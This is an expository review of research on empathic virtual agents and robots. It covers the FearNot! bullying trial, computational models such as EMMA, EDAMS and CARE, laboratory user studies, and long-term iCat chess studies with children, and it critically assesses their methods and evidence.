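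Vannini and colleagues studied 770 bystanders, children whose classmates had not named them as bullies, victims or defenders at the start. They counted how many became "new defenders", children whom classmates now named as telling bullies to stop. In Germany, 13 children in the FearNot! classes had become defenders by the last questionnaire, against 4 in the control classes. The difference was significant in a simple test, but fell just short of significance once the researchers accounted for classes, gender and age (p = 0.08). In the UK, the control classes had more new defenders than the FearNot! classes, 22 against 15, though that difference was not significant either. Across both countries, 28 of the 369 children in the FearNot! classes became defenders, against 26 of the 401 in the control classes.

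Vannini and colleagues suggest that FearNot! offered British pupils little that was new, since seven of the British schools had already taken part in anti-bullying programmes, compared with one German school. That might explain why the program produced no extra defenders in Britain, but it makes it more puzzling that it was British victims who benefited.

### Empathy or practice

The same paper contains the most direct evidence on empathy. While German children used FearNot! for the first time, the software recorded the reasons they gave for their advice. The researchers scored these reasons for cognitive empathy, giving the most points to children who considered how a strategy would affect what somebody thought or felt. Children who later became defenders scored higher than those who stayed uninvolved.

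The researchers also compared how each child felt after the session with how the child thought the victim felt, and treated a close match as emotional contagion. New defenders showed the most contagion among girls but the least among boys. The result for boys suggests that sharing a victim's distress may sometimes get in the way of helping.

These results come from only a few new defenders, and the measurements are from the first session. They may show only that children who were already good at taking other people's perspectives were more likely to stand up for classmates later. The new defenders were also more popular from the start, which presumably makes it safer to confront a bully. There is no comparable measure of empathy for the control classes, so the study can't show that FearNot! increased empathy.

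The evidence for practice is that, among victims in the FearNot! classes, each additional conversation with the virtual victim went with 9 per cent higher odds of escaping bullying. The number of episodes watched and the total time at the computer made no difference. Sapouna and colleagues think this suggests that active involvement helped, and speculate that seeing their advice succeed gave bullied children more confidence. But the children worked at their own pace, and those who had more conversations may have been quicker readers or more confident to begin with. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers looked at British victims alone, the only group in which FearNot! seemed to work.

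The trial compared FearNot! with ordinary lessons, so it could not show whether any benefit came from the sympathetic victim or from practice in giving advice. To separate the two, researchers would need another group of children who chose strategies and saw the same outcomes without a character to care about, perhaps in a text quiz. If those children did just as well, John's crying, frightened planning and other emotional behaviour would have made the lesson more engaging but no more effective.

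## How an agent computes an empathic response

In FearNot!, the child did the empathising, but an agent that expresses empathy has to produce the response itself. Programmers usually split this into four steps: working out what the other person feels, generating an emotion in response, adjusting that emotion, and expressing it.

### The pipeline

Suppose a program with a camera took Nora's place in the kitchen. The recognition step would take as input Tom's face, his posture and perhaps the fact that a letter had arrived, and return a label with a probability, such as "sad, 70 per cent", or a point in PAD space. This step would fail if Tom were hiding his disappointment.

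The generation step turns this estimate into an emotion for the agent. The simplest rule is to copy the estimated emotion. This works acceptably for sadness, but if Tom is angry with the agent, copying makes the agent angry too.

The modulation step combines the new emotion with facts about the agent and its relationship to Tom, and returns a stronger, weaker or different emotion. In 2006, Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer gave a reason for such a step, arguing that people would live in permanent emotional turmoil if they caught every emotion they saw. Paiva and colleagues sort the factors into four groups: the emotion itself (sadness is easier to share than jealousy), the relationship, the situation, and the observer's own mood and personality. Some of these influences would be odd to build into an agent. People empathise more with members of their own group, and more with someone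 in the room than with someone far away. Hoffman calls such tendencies biases, and an agent that copied them would respond less to strangers.

The expression step turns the final emotion into a facial expression, a tone of voice, words or an action. This step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, because an agent can arrive at a suitable emotion and still say something unsuitable.

In a simple pipeline, each step takes the previous one's output as given, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If the recognition step wrongly labels Tom as amused, the program will smile at him, and a high value for liking will make the smile broader.

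### Self-projection

Most early empathic agents relied on behaviours written for one scenario. *A Process Model of Empathy for Virtual Agents* (Rodrigues, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2015) describes a general model, built into FearNot!'s architecture, FAtiMA.

The process starts when an agent perceives an event and another character's emotional reaction to it. As Paiva and colleagues describe it, a recognition module uses the reaction to list candidate emotions and takes the most likely one as its default. Meanwhile, a *self-projection* module applies the agent's own appraisal rules as if the event had happened to the agent. The program then combines the two results into one empathic emotion.

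Self-projection resembles what Hoffman calls self-focused role-taking, in which you imagine how you would feel in someone else's place. Hoffman distinguishes this from other-focused role-taking, in which you imagine how the other person feels. That takes more mental effort because you have to consider what they want and believe. In a 1969 study by Stotland, people responded more strongly when they imagined themselves in the situation than when they imagined the other person's feelings. Self-projection is also easy to program because the agent can reuse the appraisal rules it already has for its own emotions.

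Four factors then modulate the emotion, according to Boukricha, Wachsmuth and colleagues, in *Empathy and its Modulation in a Virtual Human*:

- *Similarity* is how well the results of recognition and self-projection agree.
- *Affective link* is how much the agent likes the other character. The higher the average of similarity and affective link, the stronger the empathic emotion.
- *Mood* affects the empathic emotion as it affects the agent's other emotions.
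- *Personality* is the agent's resistance to particular emotions.

Self-projection can fail because the agent's rules encode its own goals, which may differ from the other person's. Suppose Tom applied for the job only to please his parents and dreaded moving to another city, so he is relieved when he reads the rejection. An agent whose rules treat a rejection as the failure of an important goal will compute disappointment. More careful reasoning with the same rules won't help, because they don't represent Tom's goals. The method works best when everyone wants much the same thing, as in a game that all the players are trying to win.

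The recognition module offers some protection, since Tom may look relieved, but the two modules then disagree, which lowers the similarity score and weakens the response. As an illustration, if the agent's liking for Tom is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of liking and similarity is 0.9 when the modules agree perfectly and 0.5 when similarity drops to 0.2. The agent therefore responds less to people whose goals differ from its own, even when it has read their faces correctly. The response also weakens when the recognition module misreads a face or when somebody hides their distress, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish between these cases. If Tom hides his relief out of politeness, both modules may agree on disappointment, and the agent will respond strongly to a feeling he doesn't have.

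A better method would appraise the event against Tom's goals, but the agent has to find out what those goals are. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, a program from 1992, inferred another agent's goals from that agent's emotional reactions, so it could identify a goal only after the goal had caused an emotion.

### Facial mimicry

EMMA (Empathic MultiModal Agent) is a virtual human from Bielefeld University. Its software starts from the other's facial expression instead of the situation. *Modeling Empathy for a Virtual Human* (Boukricha and Wachsmuth, 2011) describes a scenario in which EMMA and a second virtual human, MAX, make small talk with a visitor. The visitor can compliment or insult either of them, and EMMA responds to MAX's feelings.

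EMMA's face has 44 adjustable "action units", which imitate facial muscle movements. To find out what these movements convey, the Bielefeld team generated 3,517 random expressions and had 353 people rate them for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The team used the ratings to calculate how strongly each unit should be active at each point in PAD space. An earlier paper on the system, *Pleasure-arousal-dominance driven facial expression simulation*, reports a repertoire of about 6,000 faces.

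The program normally uses this map to turn an emotion into an expression, but for mimicry it uses the map in reverse. It translates MAX's expression into the corresponding settings of EMMA's face and looks up the matching PAD point. In effect, the program works out what EMMA would be feeling if she made that face.

Like self-projection, this method treats the other as a copy of the agent, but it assumes they have the same face rather than the same goals. It can go wrong even under ideal conditions. The software receives the values of MAX's facial muscles directly, without a camera, and still interprets MAX's angry face as merely annoyed.

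After EMMA recognizes MAX's emotion, the program triggers an empathic response only if MAX's PAD point moves more than a set distance within a short time or lies more than a set distance from neutral. These thresholds keep EMMA from reacting to every small change, but the program would also miss a mood that worsened slowly and never became extreme.

### The EMMA equations

Once MAX's emotion has passed a threshold, the program combines it with EMMA's current emotion. Each emotion in the first equation is a PAD point, so the program does the calculation separately for pleasure, arousal and dominance:

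modulated emotion = own emotion + *m* × (perceived emotion − own emotion)

*m* = (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

The *p* values are factors such as liking and familiarity, each between 0 and 1, and the *w* values are their weights. Their weighted average, *m*, sets how far EMMA moves from its own emotion towards MAX's, from no change at 0 to a full match at 1. EMMA's mood affects the result because it is the starting point.

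The result has to be close enough to MAX's emotion to make sense as a response. Boukricha and colleagues therefore put a box around each emotion in PAD space. If the modulated emotion falls outside the box around MAX's emotion, the program suppresses it. In an example from the 2011 paper, EMMA is happy and MAX is annoyed, and the calculation lands on surprise, which the designers did not count as close enough. Inside the box, a further equation gives the degree of empathy:

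degree of empathy = (1 − *d* / *d*max)²

Here *d* is the distance between the modulated emotion and MAX's, and *d*max is the greatest possible distance inside the box. Differences in pleasure count most towards the distance and differences in dominance least. The higher the degree of empathy, the more slowly the emotion fades.

The following example is illustrative, with invented coordinates and weights. A visitor has just complimented EMMA and insulted MAX. EMMA's own emotion has a pleasure of 0.6 and an arousal of 0.2, and the program reads MAX as having a pleasure of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.6. Their dominance is the same, so it drops out. Liking for MAX is 0.8 with a weight of 1, and familiarity is 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. Then

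*m* = (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.7

modulated pleasure = 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.6 − 0.6) = −0.24

modulated arousal = 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.48

EMMA has gone from happy to mildly displeased. Her new emotion differs from MAX's by 0.36 in pleasure and 0.12 in arousal. If squared differences in pleasure have a weight of 1 and those in arousal a weight of 0.5, the distance is √(0.36² + 0.5 × 0.12²), or about 0.37. If her new emotion lies inside the box and *d*max is 0.8, the degree of empathy is (1 − 0.37 / 0.8)², or about 0.29.

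The table compares this case with two others, each of which changes one number.

| Case | *m* | Modulated pleasure and arousal | Distance from MAX's emotion | Degree of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pleasure 0.6, liking 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.24, 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Own pleasure 0, liking 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.42, 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Own pleasure 0.6, liking 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.86 | 0 (outside the box) |

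Without the compliment, EMMA's degree of empathy would have been almost twice as high, even though its liking for MAX is the same. With a liking of only 0.2, EMMA stays happy while MAX is angry.

Boukricha and colleagues tested EMMA just after a compliment, varying only its liking for MAX. Liking values of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave degrees of empathy of 0, 0.25 and 1. At 0.5, the modulated emotion was "concentrated", the model's neutral state. They justify such mismatches between EMMA's emotion and MAX's with Hoffman's view that an empathic emotion need only fit the other's situation. But the equations contain no information about MAX's situation, so a neutral face counts as a fitting response to the insulted MAX only because the designers made the box of accepted emotions large enough to include it.

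The model has no negative values for liking, so EMMA can ignore MAX's misfortune but can't gloat over it. The degree of empathy measures only how closely EMMA matches MAX's emotion, although in another scenario it also influenced how MAX helped a person build a tower.

The final emotion sets EMMA's expression and tone of voice, and higher arousal makes EMMA blink and breathe faster. Separate rules choose the words. In the 2011 version, if MAX's pleasure rises but stays negative, EMMA tells the visitor, "Be kinder to MAX!" The rule treats the visitor as the cause of MAX's bad mood because mimicry can't identify a cause. The words can also obscure the degree of empathy the model has computed. In the later test, EMMA always scolded the visitor, and 30 viewers rated EMMA as slightly "feeling with MAX" even when that degree was 0.

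### Inferring feelings from requests

A program can also infer an emotion from what someone is trying to do. *An Empathic Virtual Dialog Agent to Improve Human-Machine Interaction* (Ochs, Pelachaud and Sadek, 2008) takes this approach with EDAMS, a talking head that answers requests about email. Users choose their requests from a list of sentences.

The researchers first analysed conversations between people and two spoken information services, one about the stock exchange and the other about restaurants in Paris. Two annotators marked where users expressed negative emotions. These tended to occur when users failed to achieve what they intended, sometimes because the system had misunderstood them. The recordings contained no positive emotions, so the researchers had to derive the rule for those from theory.

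Ochs and colleagues combined these findings with Klaus Scherer's work on appraisal. Their model asks the usual appraisal questions about goals, causes and coping, and also whether the user expected the event. The answers lead to five emotions:

- satisfaction, if the user's intention succeeds;
- frustration, if it fails;
- irritation, if it fails but the user could achieve it another way;
- sadness, if it fails and the user knows no other way;
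- anger, if it fails because the agent misunderstood the user.

The user's emotion is stronger if the outcome was unexpected, if the user had put in a lot of effort, or if the intention was important. It is weaker if the user can cope. The agent then generates the same type of emotion on the user's behalf. This gives it a wider range of emotions than agents based on the OCC model, most of which could only simulate feeling happy or sorry for someone.

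Modulation in this model again takes the form of a degree of empathy, but it is an input that affects the strength of the agent's emotion, whereas in EMMA it is a result. This model's degree of empathy rises with the agent's similarity to the user and the closeness of their relationship. It also depends on *deservingness*, the OCC model's term for whether someone deserves what happened. According to Boukricha and colleagues, a 2012 version of this empathy model uses liking and deservingness. In EDAMS itself, the programmer enters values for the degree of empathy, the importance of each intention, and the user's confidence of achieving it, so the program doesn't evaluate deservingness.

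If a user asks EDAMS to close a mailbox that isn't open, its face shows frustration. If the user asks to contact someone called Bobby, which EDAMS can't arrange, it shows sadness. EDAMS avoids the main error of self-projection because it takes the goal from the user's request instead of its own rules. But a request covers only a small part of what somebody wants. When a user asks for new messages, EDAMS shows satisfaction and reads them out, because the request has succeeded. If Tom's rejection had arrived by email, EDAMS would have looked satisfied while reading it to him. Ochs and colleagues acknowledge that a more complete model would have to include other goals.

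Anger also shows why copying an emotion isn't enough. When the user selects "No, it is not what I want", the program infers that the user is angry with it and displays anger. Ochs and colleagues meant the program to express anger at itself, but an angry face doesn't show who the anger is directed at. They were unsure about displaying anger and suggested sadness as an alternative.

### Learning from examples

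CARE (Companion-Assisted Reactive Empathizer), from North Carolina State University, learns its rules from people. *Learning Empathy* (McQuiggan and Lester, 2006) justifies this approach on the grounds that psychologists had studied empathy for only about two decades and had no model of it as detailed as the OCC model of emotion.

The first version used a computer game called Treasure Hunt. Twenty-five people searched a virtual island for treasure while a companion character followed them. In another room, one of six "empathisers" watched the game and chose the companion's emotion from a set of six, such as joyful, frustrated or fearful. The companion then expressed it, for instance by saying that this was becoming quite frustrating. Empathisers couldn't see or hear the player, so they had to rely on information the program would also have.

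The software recorded 192 features of the game, including the time since the last find and whether the player had visited the docks. McQuiggan and Lester trained one model to predict when an empathiser would respond and another to predict which emotion they would choose. They scored the models by the area under a curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The better method for predicting timing, a decision tree, scored 0.89. The better method for predicting emotion, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent), scored lower, with 0.80 for excitement and 0.74 for fear.

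These scores measure agreement with six people, not whether the responses helped anyone. Female empathisers produced a disproportionate share of the responses, so the model partly learned how often particular people comment. Players often said afterwards that the companion seemed to be there only for "emotional commentary".

McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents*, used players as judges of whether to respond with *parallel empathy*, which expresses the same emotion as the user, or *reactive empathy*, which expresses a different one that may improve the user's mood. For a frustrated player, a parallel response would be "I feel frustrated by this as well", and a reactive one would express confidence that the player can do it.

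Thirty-five students played Crystal Island, a game about tracing an infectious disease. When a player approached one of six characters, the character asked how they felt, and the player chose from ten emotions. Each character then gave the one type of empathic reply assigned to it, either parallel or reactive. The player rated the reply from 1 (useless) to 4 (very comforting). The researchers kept the well-rated replies and trained three kinds of model to predict whether each was parallel or reactive.

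The table shows how often the models were right about replies with the top rating. Always answering "reactive" would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

| Information given to the model | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in the game | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Situation and reported emotion | 74% | 87% | 83% |
| The above, plus heart rate and skin conductance | 75% | 95% | 84% |
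| Situation, reported emotion and personal characteristics | 74% | 98% | 97% |

An accuracy of 98 per cent is suspiciously high for a judgement on which people often disagree. The correct answer depended on which character was speaking, and the situation data included the player's location and the characters they had already met. A model could therefore do well by identifying the speaker, without learning anything about which reply suited the player.

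The testing method may have made this easier. The larger dataset, which also includes replies rated 3, has 5,768 entries from 35 people who played for at most 35 minutes each. With more than four favourable entries per person per minute, many probably came from the same conversation. The researchers split the entries into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, but they don't mention keeping each person's entries together. Age, gender and questionnaire scores stay the same throughout a game, so a model could have used them to recognise a player it had already seen in training. Testing on new players would have shown whether the results depended on this.

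The ratings are also limited because nobody compared a parallel and a reactive reply to the same situation, so a high rating for one kind doesn't show that the other would have been worse. About half of all replies got a low rating. McQuiggan and colleagues suggest that some frustrated or confused players would have preferred a hint about the game to either kind of empathy.

### Theory or data

CARE is the clearest example of data-driven design among these models, while the models of Rodrigues and of Boukricha and Wachsmuth are mainly theory-driven. EMMA shows how much a programmer may have to add to a psychological theory. In Hoffman's theory, an empathic emotion should fit the other's situation, but the theory doesn't specify the thresholds, the weights, the size of the boxes or the square in the second equation. Boukricha and colleagues chose the square because it gave smooth values, and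 they describe their parameter values as a matter of design and evaluation. If EMMA responds badly, the fault may lie in Hoffman's theory or in one of these additions, and an experiment on the whole system can't easily show which.

Learning from data avoids some of this guesswork but makes the model specific to its training setting. A rule about whether the player has visited the docks is useless in an email assistant. Even a more general rule, such as showing frustration when time is running out, may not suit a person waiting for medical results. Using CARE for a new task requires choosing new features and running new training sessions. Rodrigues's model is easier to transfer because its appraisal rules refer to goals, though someone still has to write the goals for each scenario.

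The two approaches overlap. CARE's designers chose its six emotions to span a psychological model of pleasantness and arousal, and they took the distinction between parallel and reactive empathy from the psychologist Mark Davis. Ochs and colleagues used recordings to decide which parts of appraisal theory mattered in conversations with a machine. They hoped their model would apply to any domain, but cautioned that it needed testing in others because their recordings came from information services.

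Large language models have since made learned empathy far less dependent on a single setting, because they train on large amounts of text about all kinds of situations. Lim and Yalçin point out that these models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older systems. In EMMA, a designer can make a character less sympathetic by lowering one number, and can calculate the effect in advance.

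## What empathic responses did to users in laboratory studies

In most experiments on how an agent's sympathy affected users, people played a game or did something stressful in a single short session, and the researchers varied how a program or character reacted to them.

### An apology from the computer

In an early study, *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) tested a system with neither a face nor a voice. They asked 70 people to try what they said was a new web-based game. Players hunted for treasure in a maze for five minutes, with a chance of winning $100. For half of them, their character kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the internet connection were failing.

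Players then filled in one of three on-screen questionnaires. The first didn't ask about their feelings. The second let them describe any problems and how they felt, but gave no reply. The third asked how frustrated they were and responded to the answer, for example with "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." It then asked whether this description was right, added a sympathetic sentence matched to their frustration, and apologised for the computer's part in the bad experience. The program didn't have to recognise emotions, because players reported their own.

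Finally, everybody played again without delays. The researchers had deliberately made the game boring, and players had to play for at least three minutes but could continue for up to twenty. Among players whose first game had kept freezing, those who received the sympathetic questionnaire played for about 16 minutes on average. Those whose feelings the computer had ignored played for just under 12 minutes, and those who had vented without getting a reply played for 9. Across all 70 players, the sympathetic version led to significantly longer play than either of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

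Klein and colleagues conclude that the program relieved frustration. The increase in playing time is large for a few lines of text, but the evidence that relief caused it is weaker. Players' ratings of their frustration after the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three versions. The sympathetic version also lengthened play among people whose first game had run smoothly, who had less frustration to relieve. Perhaps people give more time to a computer that has treated them considerately. The apology alone might also have been enough, since the experiment didn't test it separately from the sympathy.

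Whatever the reason, people spent longer with the system that had annoyed them. In a longer 2002 paper on the experiment, Klein and colleagues discuss how others might misuse the technique. For instance, a company might find it cheaper to add a sympathetic message than to fix the delays.

### Emotion about the user

Unlike a neutral character, a sympathetic one shows emotion, and that emotion is about the user. The experiment with the robotic head EDDIE could not separate the effects of these two differences. *Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005) separated them in an experiment where 96 people played blackjack alongside an on-screen character. The experiment independently varied whether the character showed emotion about its own fortunes and whether it showed emotion about the user's.

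When the character showed emotion about what happened to the user, users found it more likeable and trustworthy, and felt more cared for and supported. Emotion about what happened to the character itself had no such effect, which is good evidence that expressiveness alone doesn't produce these responses. But people can rate a character as trustworthy and still ignore its advice, so the ratings don't show how much users would have relied on it.

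It is less clear that sympathy calms people. Helmut Prendinger and Mitsuru Ishizuka built the Empathic Companion, an animated character that accompanied the user through a virtual job interview. The program interpreted signals from body sensors as emotions, and the companion responded with empathic feedback. The companion had no significant overall effect. Signs of lower arousal appeared only when the researchers looked at the periods when users were listening to the interviewer's questions. An interview has several phases, and researchers who examine more of them are more likely to find a difference by chance. Paiva and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that empathic agents reduce stress.

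*I can help you change!* (Lisetti, Amini and colleagues, 2013) describes a virtual alcohol counsellor that adapts its words and expressions to the user. The counsellor delivers a brief motivational intervention, a short conversation meant to encourage people to change their behaviour. The researchers took the content from an existing computer-based programme for problem drinkers and compared three ways of delivering it: text only, a neutral character and a character with some empathic abilities. Users rated each version on measures such as acceptance, enjoyment and intention to use it.

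Lisetti and colleagues describe the results as positive, but none of these ratings measures drinking. An enjoyable counsellor may help because people are less likely to abandon it, or it may be more pleasant than the text but no more effective.

### Responses that did not fit

In these experiments, users generally liked and trusted agents more when the agents' responses suited the user's situation, and unsuitable responses could reduce trust. The most direct evidence comes from *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (Cramer and colleagues, 2010), in which 133 people watched videos of a robot responding accurately, neutrally or inaccurately to a person in a pleasant or unpleasant situation. Paiva and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that empathic agents gain trust, but its main result on trust was that participants trusted the robot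 less when its response didn't match the person's feelings.

A response can also match a person's feelings and still be odd coming from that particular agent. Becker, Prendinger and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Affective Feedback of the 3D Agent Max*, had 32 people, almost all of them Japanese, play the card game Skip-Bo against the virtual human MAX. Eight people played against each of four versions:

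- a MAX that showed no emotion;
- a self-centred MAX that reacted only to its own play, for example by looking happy when it could move a card;
- a negatively empathic MAX that was also distressed by the player's good moves and smiled sarcastically at their frustration;
- a positively empathic MAX that was also happy for the player's progress and sorry for their distress.

MAX played to win in every version, and players knew they would earn extra money for beating it.

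The researchers measured players' skin conductance around the moments when either side made good progress. It was highest with the positively empathic MAX, and significantly higher than with the self-centred or negatively empathic versions. Becker and colleagues interpret this as stress, and suggest that players found it unnatural for an opponent to be pleased by their success. The positively empathic MAX also smiled most of the time, whatever state the player was in, so its expression may often not have matched the player's feelings. Players rated the emotionless MAX as the most irritating, followed by the positively empathic one.

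The stress interpretation is doubtful because tension in a jaw muscle, which the researchers treated as a sign of negative feeling, was lowest with the positively empathic MAX. High arousal without much negative feeling could just as well be amusement or excitement. The statistical results are also less certain than they look, because the tests treated the 87 moments as independent even though they came from only 32 people, and moments from the same player are likely to be similar.

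The right emotion plausibly depends on the agent's role. Blackjack players bet against the dealer, not each other, so Brave's character could be glad for the user without contradiction. MAX was trying to beat the user, so it could not convincingly be glad for them.

The risk of responding wrongly gave designers a reason to restrict what users could say. Bickmore and Schulman (2007), in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, tested whether the restriction was worthwhile. Sixteen young adults took an arithmetic test with time limits slightly too short for them, an irritating noise after each failure, and a running comparison with a supposedly average score. Afterwards Louise, a life-sized character on a screen, asked how they felt. In one version, they chose from six answers, such as "stressed" or "great", and Louise gave a suitable reply with a concerned or happy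 face. In the other, they could speak freely, but Louise always replied "Really? That is interesting to hear." Everyone tried both versions, and a hidden experimenter performed the speech recognition.

People's positive mood fell by 2.5 points from before the test to after it with the version with set answers, and by 4.9 points with the other version. They were also more satisfied with Louise in the version with set answers, though not very satisfied with either (3.2 against 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). The other six measures, including negative mood, heart rate and how much Louise seemed to care, did not differ significantly between the versions.

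Bickmore and Schulman's experiment suggests that a short menu and a few prepared replies can comfort people somewhat better than letting them speak freely and replying politely without regard to what they said. It can't support their conclusion that sophisticated emotion recognition is unnecessary and can even be counterproductive, because neither version of their agent, Louise, used any. A program that understood people half the time might have done better or worse.

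### What perceived empathy measures

Louise's script was very small, consisting of six answers and matching replies. An agent with a detailed model of the user's goals would have received the same ratings if it had said the same things.

Suppose two agents meet Tom after his rejection. One has inferred what he wanted from the job, while the other follows a rule to say "I'm so sorry" to anyone who gets a rejection letter. If Tom is disappointed, both offer the same sympathy, and he will find them equally empathic. They respond differently only if he is relieved, because the first agent can then congratulate him. An experiment could therefore distinguish them by including people with unusual goals, or situations the script's designer had not foreseen. The experiments above compared different displays, not different ways of arriving at the same display, so their results can't show whether an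 agent with a better model of people would do better than one with a better script.

Skin conductance may be harder to fake than a questionnaire rating, but both measure the user rather than the agent. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot validate emotion simulations directly, and propose using physiological measurements to evaluate the simulations' effects.

Users' ratings of an agent's empathy aren't a very precise measure of the empathy it displays. In an experiment where people played the card game Skip-Bo against the virtual agent MAX, those who faced either of the two empathic versions found MAX's appearance more attractive than the other players did, although the character was the same. Their general impression of MAX apparently influenced how they rated its appearance, and general impressions could influence ratings of empathy too.

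Cramer and colleagues found that when the situation in the video was unpleasant, viewers rated the robot's empathic abilities higher if it responded as though the situation were pleasant. Viewers may have taken its cheerfulness for an attempt to cheer the person up, which McQuiggan and colleagues would call reactive empathy. But a mismatched response also reduced trust, so a designer who relied on the empathy ratings could have chosen the robot that people trusted less.

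Recent researchers have better technology but still rely heavily on users' ratings. In *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction*, Park, Yoon and Lee (2025) had 70 people talk to a virtual counsellor about romantic problems for 15 minutes. The counsellor had three versions, all with dialogue from a language model and content meant to be equivalent. Its face stayed neutral in the first version and matched its own words in the second. In the third, its face also responded to the user's facial expressions, recorded by a camera.

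The third version scored significantly higher than the first for "affective empathy", but not for "cognitive empathy", which covered whether the counsellor seemed to understand the user. However, the questions on affective empathy included whether users felt emotionally close to the counsellor, and a person can feel close to someone who doesn't share their feelings.

Park and colleagues credit the higher score to the counsellor's ability to read the user's face. The relevant comparison is between the second and third versions, and the difference between them was not significant at the usual level (*p* was between 0.05 and 0.10). Another version, whose face moved just as much but followed a different user's expressions, could have helped test this explanation. If people had felt equally close to that counsellor, the benefit would have come from a livelier face.

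Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, defend perceived empathy as the right thing to measure. They argue that what matters is whether an agent's behaviour meets the user's needs, not whether the agent has an inner mechanism for sharing emotions. This is reasonable for making a conversation more helpful or comforting, but less so for predicting what an agent will do in an untested situation, where the mechanism matters a great deal. They also cite several studies in which people rated language models' replies as more empathic than replies written by humans, which would settle most of the question of artificial empathy if ratings were enough.

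Data from one study suggest that users' ratings of empathy are hard to predict. In the study, 109 office workers had 695 conversations with language models and rated the empathy of individual replies and of whole conversations. A language model used to predict these ratings on a five-level scale chose the right level 49 per cent of the time. Users' explanations of their ratings often referred to expectations they had never mentioned in the conversation.

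A single poor reply also substantially lowered the rating of a whole conversation. Klein's program and Louise each had only one short sympathetic exchange with a user before the researchers took measurements, so there was little chance of a poor reply.

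## Empathic companion robots with children over weeks and months

A child who meets a robot for the first time will probably be delighted with it, whatever it does. Interest often falls once the robot becomes familiar, which researchers call *novelty decay*. A study that ends after twenty minutes therefore can't show whether children like the robot because it is a good companion or because it is new.

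Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put a robot called Robovie in a Japanese elementary school for two weeks. Most children lost interest after the first week, although those who kept talking to Robovie improved their English. For a later two-month trial, the team had the robot reveal new behaviours gradually and confide in the children. Their interest lasted beyond the second week, though it declined slightly.

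Repetition is a particular problem for a robot that offers sympathy, because a comforting remark may sound insincere after a child has heard it several times. Longer studies also give the robot more chances to misjudge a child.

### A chess partner that reads the child's mood

In Lisbon, Iolanda Leite and colleagues turned the iCat, a Philips research robot with an expressive cat-like face, into a chess partner for children. Cramer's videos of accurate and inaccurate empathy had used the same robot. An electronic chessboard sent the robot the position, and since the iCat had no arms, it asked the child to move its pieces. It worked without human help, except that someone had to type in the child's name.

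After each of the child's moves, a classifier estimated whether the child felt positive, neutral or negative. It combined visual cues with the state of the game, which helps to interpret ambiguous expressions. For example, a frown is more likely to mean displeasure when a child has just lost her queen than when she is thinking for a long time.

The program also appraised the move from the child's point of view and chose one of nine facial expressions. To do this, it compared what happened in the game with what it had predicted, so surprises produced different expressions from expected events. Between moves, a slower-changing mood influenced its expression. Chess suits this kind of perspective-taking because the child almost certainly wants to win.

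If the estimate of negative feeling passed a threshold, the iCat also did something supportive. Its designers took four types of support from research on how people help one another:

- information, such as advice about the game;
- tangible assistance, such as deliberately playing a bad move;
- esteem support, such as praising the child's play;
- emotional support, such as expressing care.

Children differ in what they find comforting, so the team also built a version that adapted to each child (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2012, *Modelling Empathy in Social Robotic Companions*). The software estimated the child's feeling before and after a supportive act, and if the estimate improved, it became more likely to choose that act again with the same child. However, it could easily credit the iCat's kind words when the child had cheered up because she had spotted a winning move. It also had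 little data from a few short games to correct such mistakes.

### Taking one player's side

In a 2013 study by Leite and colleagues, the iCat watched two people play a match against each other and commented on it, responding empathically to one player and neutrally to the other. Among the 31 participants, those treated empathically rated the robot as friendlier.

An advantage of this comparison is that both kinds of player saw the same robot. But the neutrally treated player also watched the robot support their opponent, so some of the difference may come from being left out. A robot that was neutral towards both players might have seemed friendlier. The study also lasted only one session, so it couldn't show whether the friendliness would last.

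### Five weeks at a Portuguese school

The team's main long-term study, published in 2014, involved 16 children aged 8 and 9 who already had chess lessons at school. Each played chess against the iCat once a week for five weeks, usually for about twenty minutes. When a child came back, the robot greeted them by name and mentioned their previous game. The children filled in questionnaires after the first and last sessions.

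The children's ratings stayed much the same for engagement, for how helpful and encouraging the robot seemed, and for most aspects of *social presence*, the sense of being with someone who has thoughts and intentions. Ratings rose for one aspect, the feeling that the child and the robot affected each other's behaviour. Paiva and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that empathic agents increase social presence and engagement, but its main result was that these ratings didn't fall.

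Leite and colleagues argued that the ratings were equivalent because the confidence intervals for the two weeks mostly overlapped. That is weak evidence with 16 children, since intervals can overlap even when there has been a real decline. A stricter test would have set in advance the smallest drop that would matter, then checked whether the data ruled it out. The children also started with an advantage on the board in weeks one, three and five, and a disadvantage in weeks two and four. Both questionnaires therefore followed easier games, which gave the children less reason to be annoyed with the robot.

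The 2014 study had no control group to show whether the empathy model kept the ratings up, so the team compared it with a long-term study they had published in 2009. The iCat in that earlier study had no empathy model, and its face showed only how well its own game was going. After five sessions, children's ratings had fallen for how much attention they and the robot paid each other, and for how much they affected each other's feelings and behaviour.

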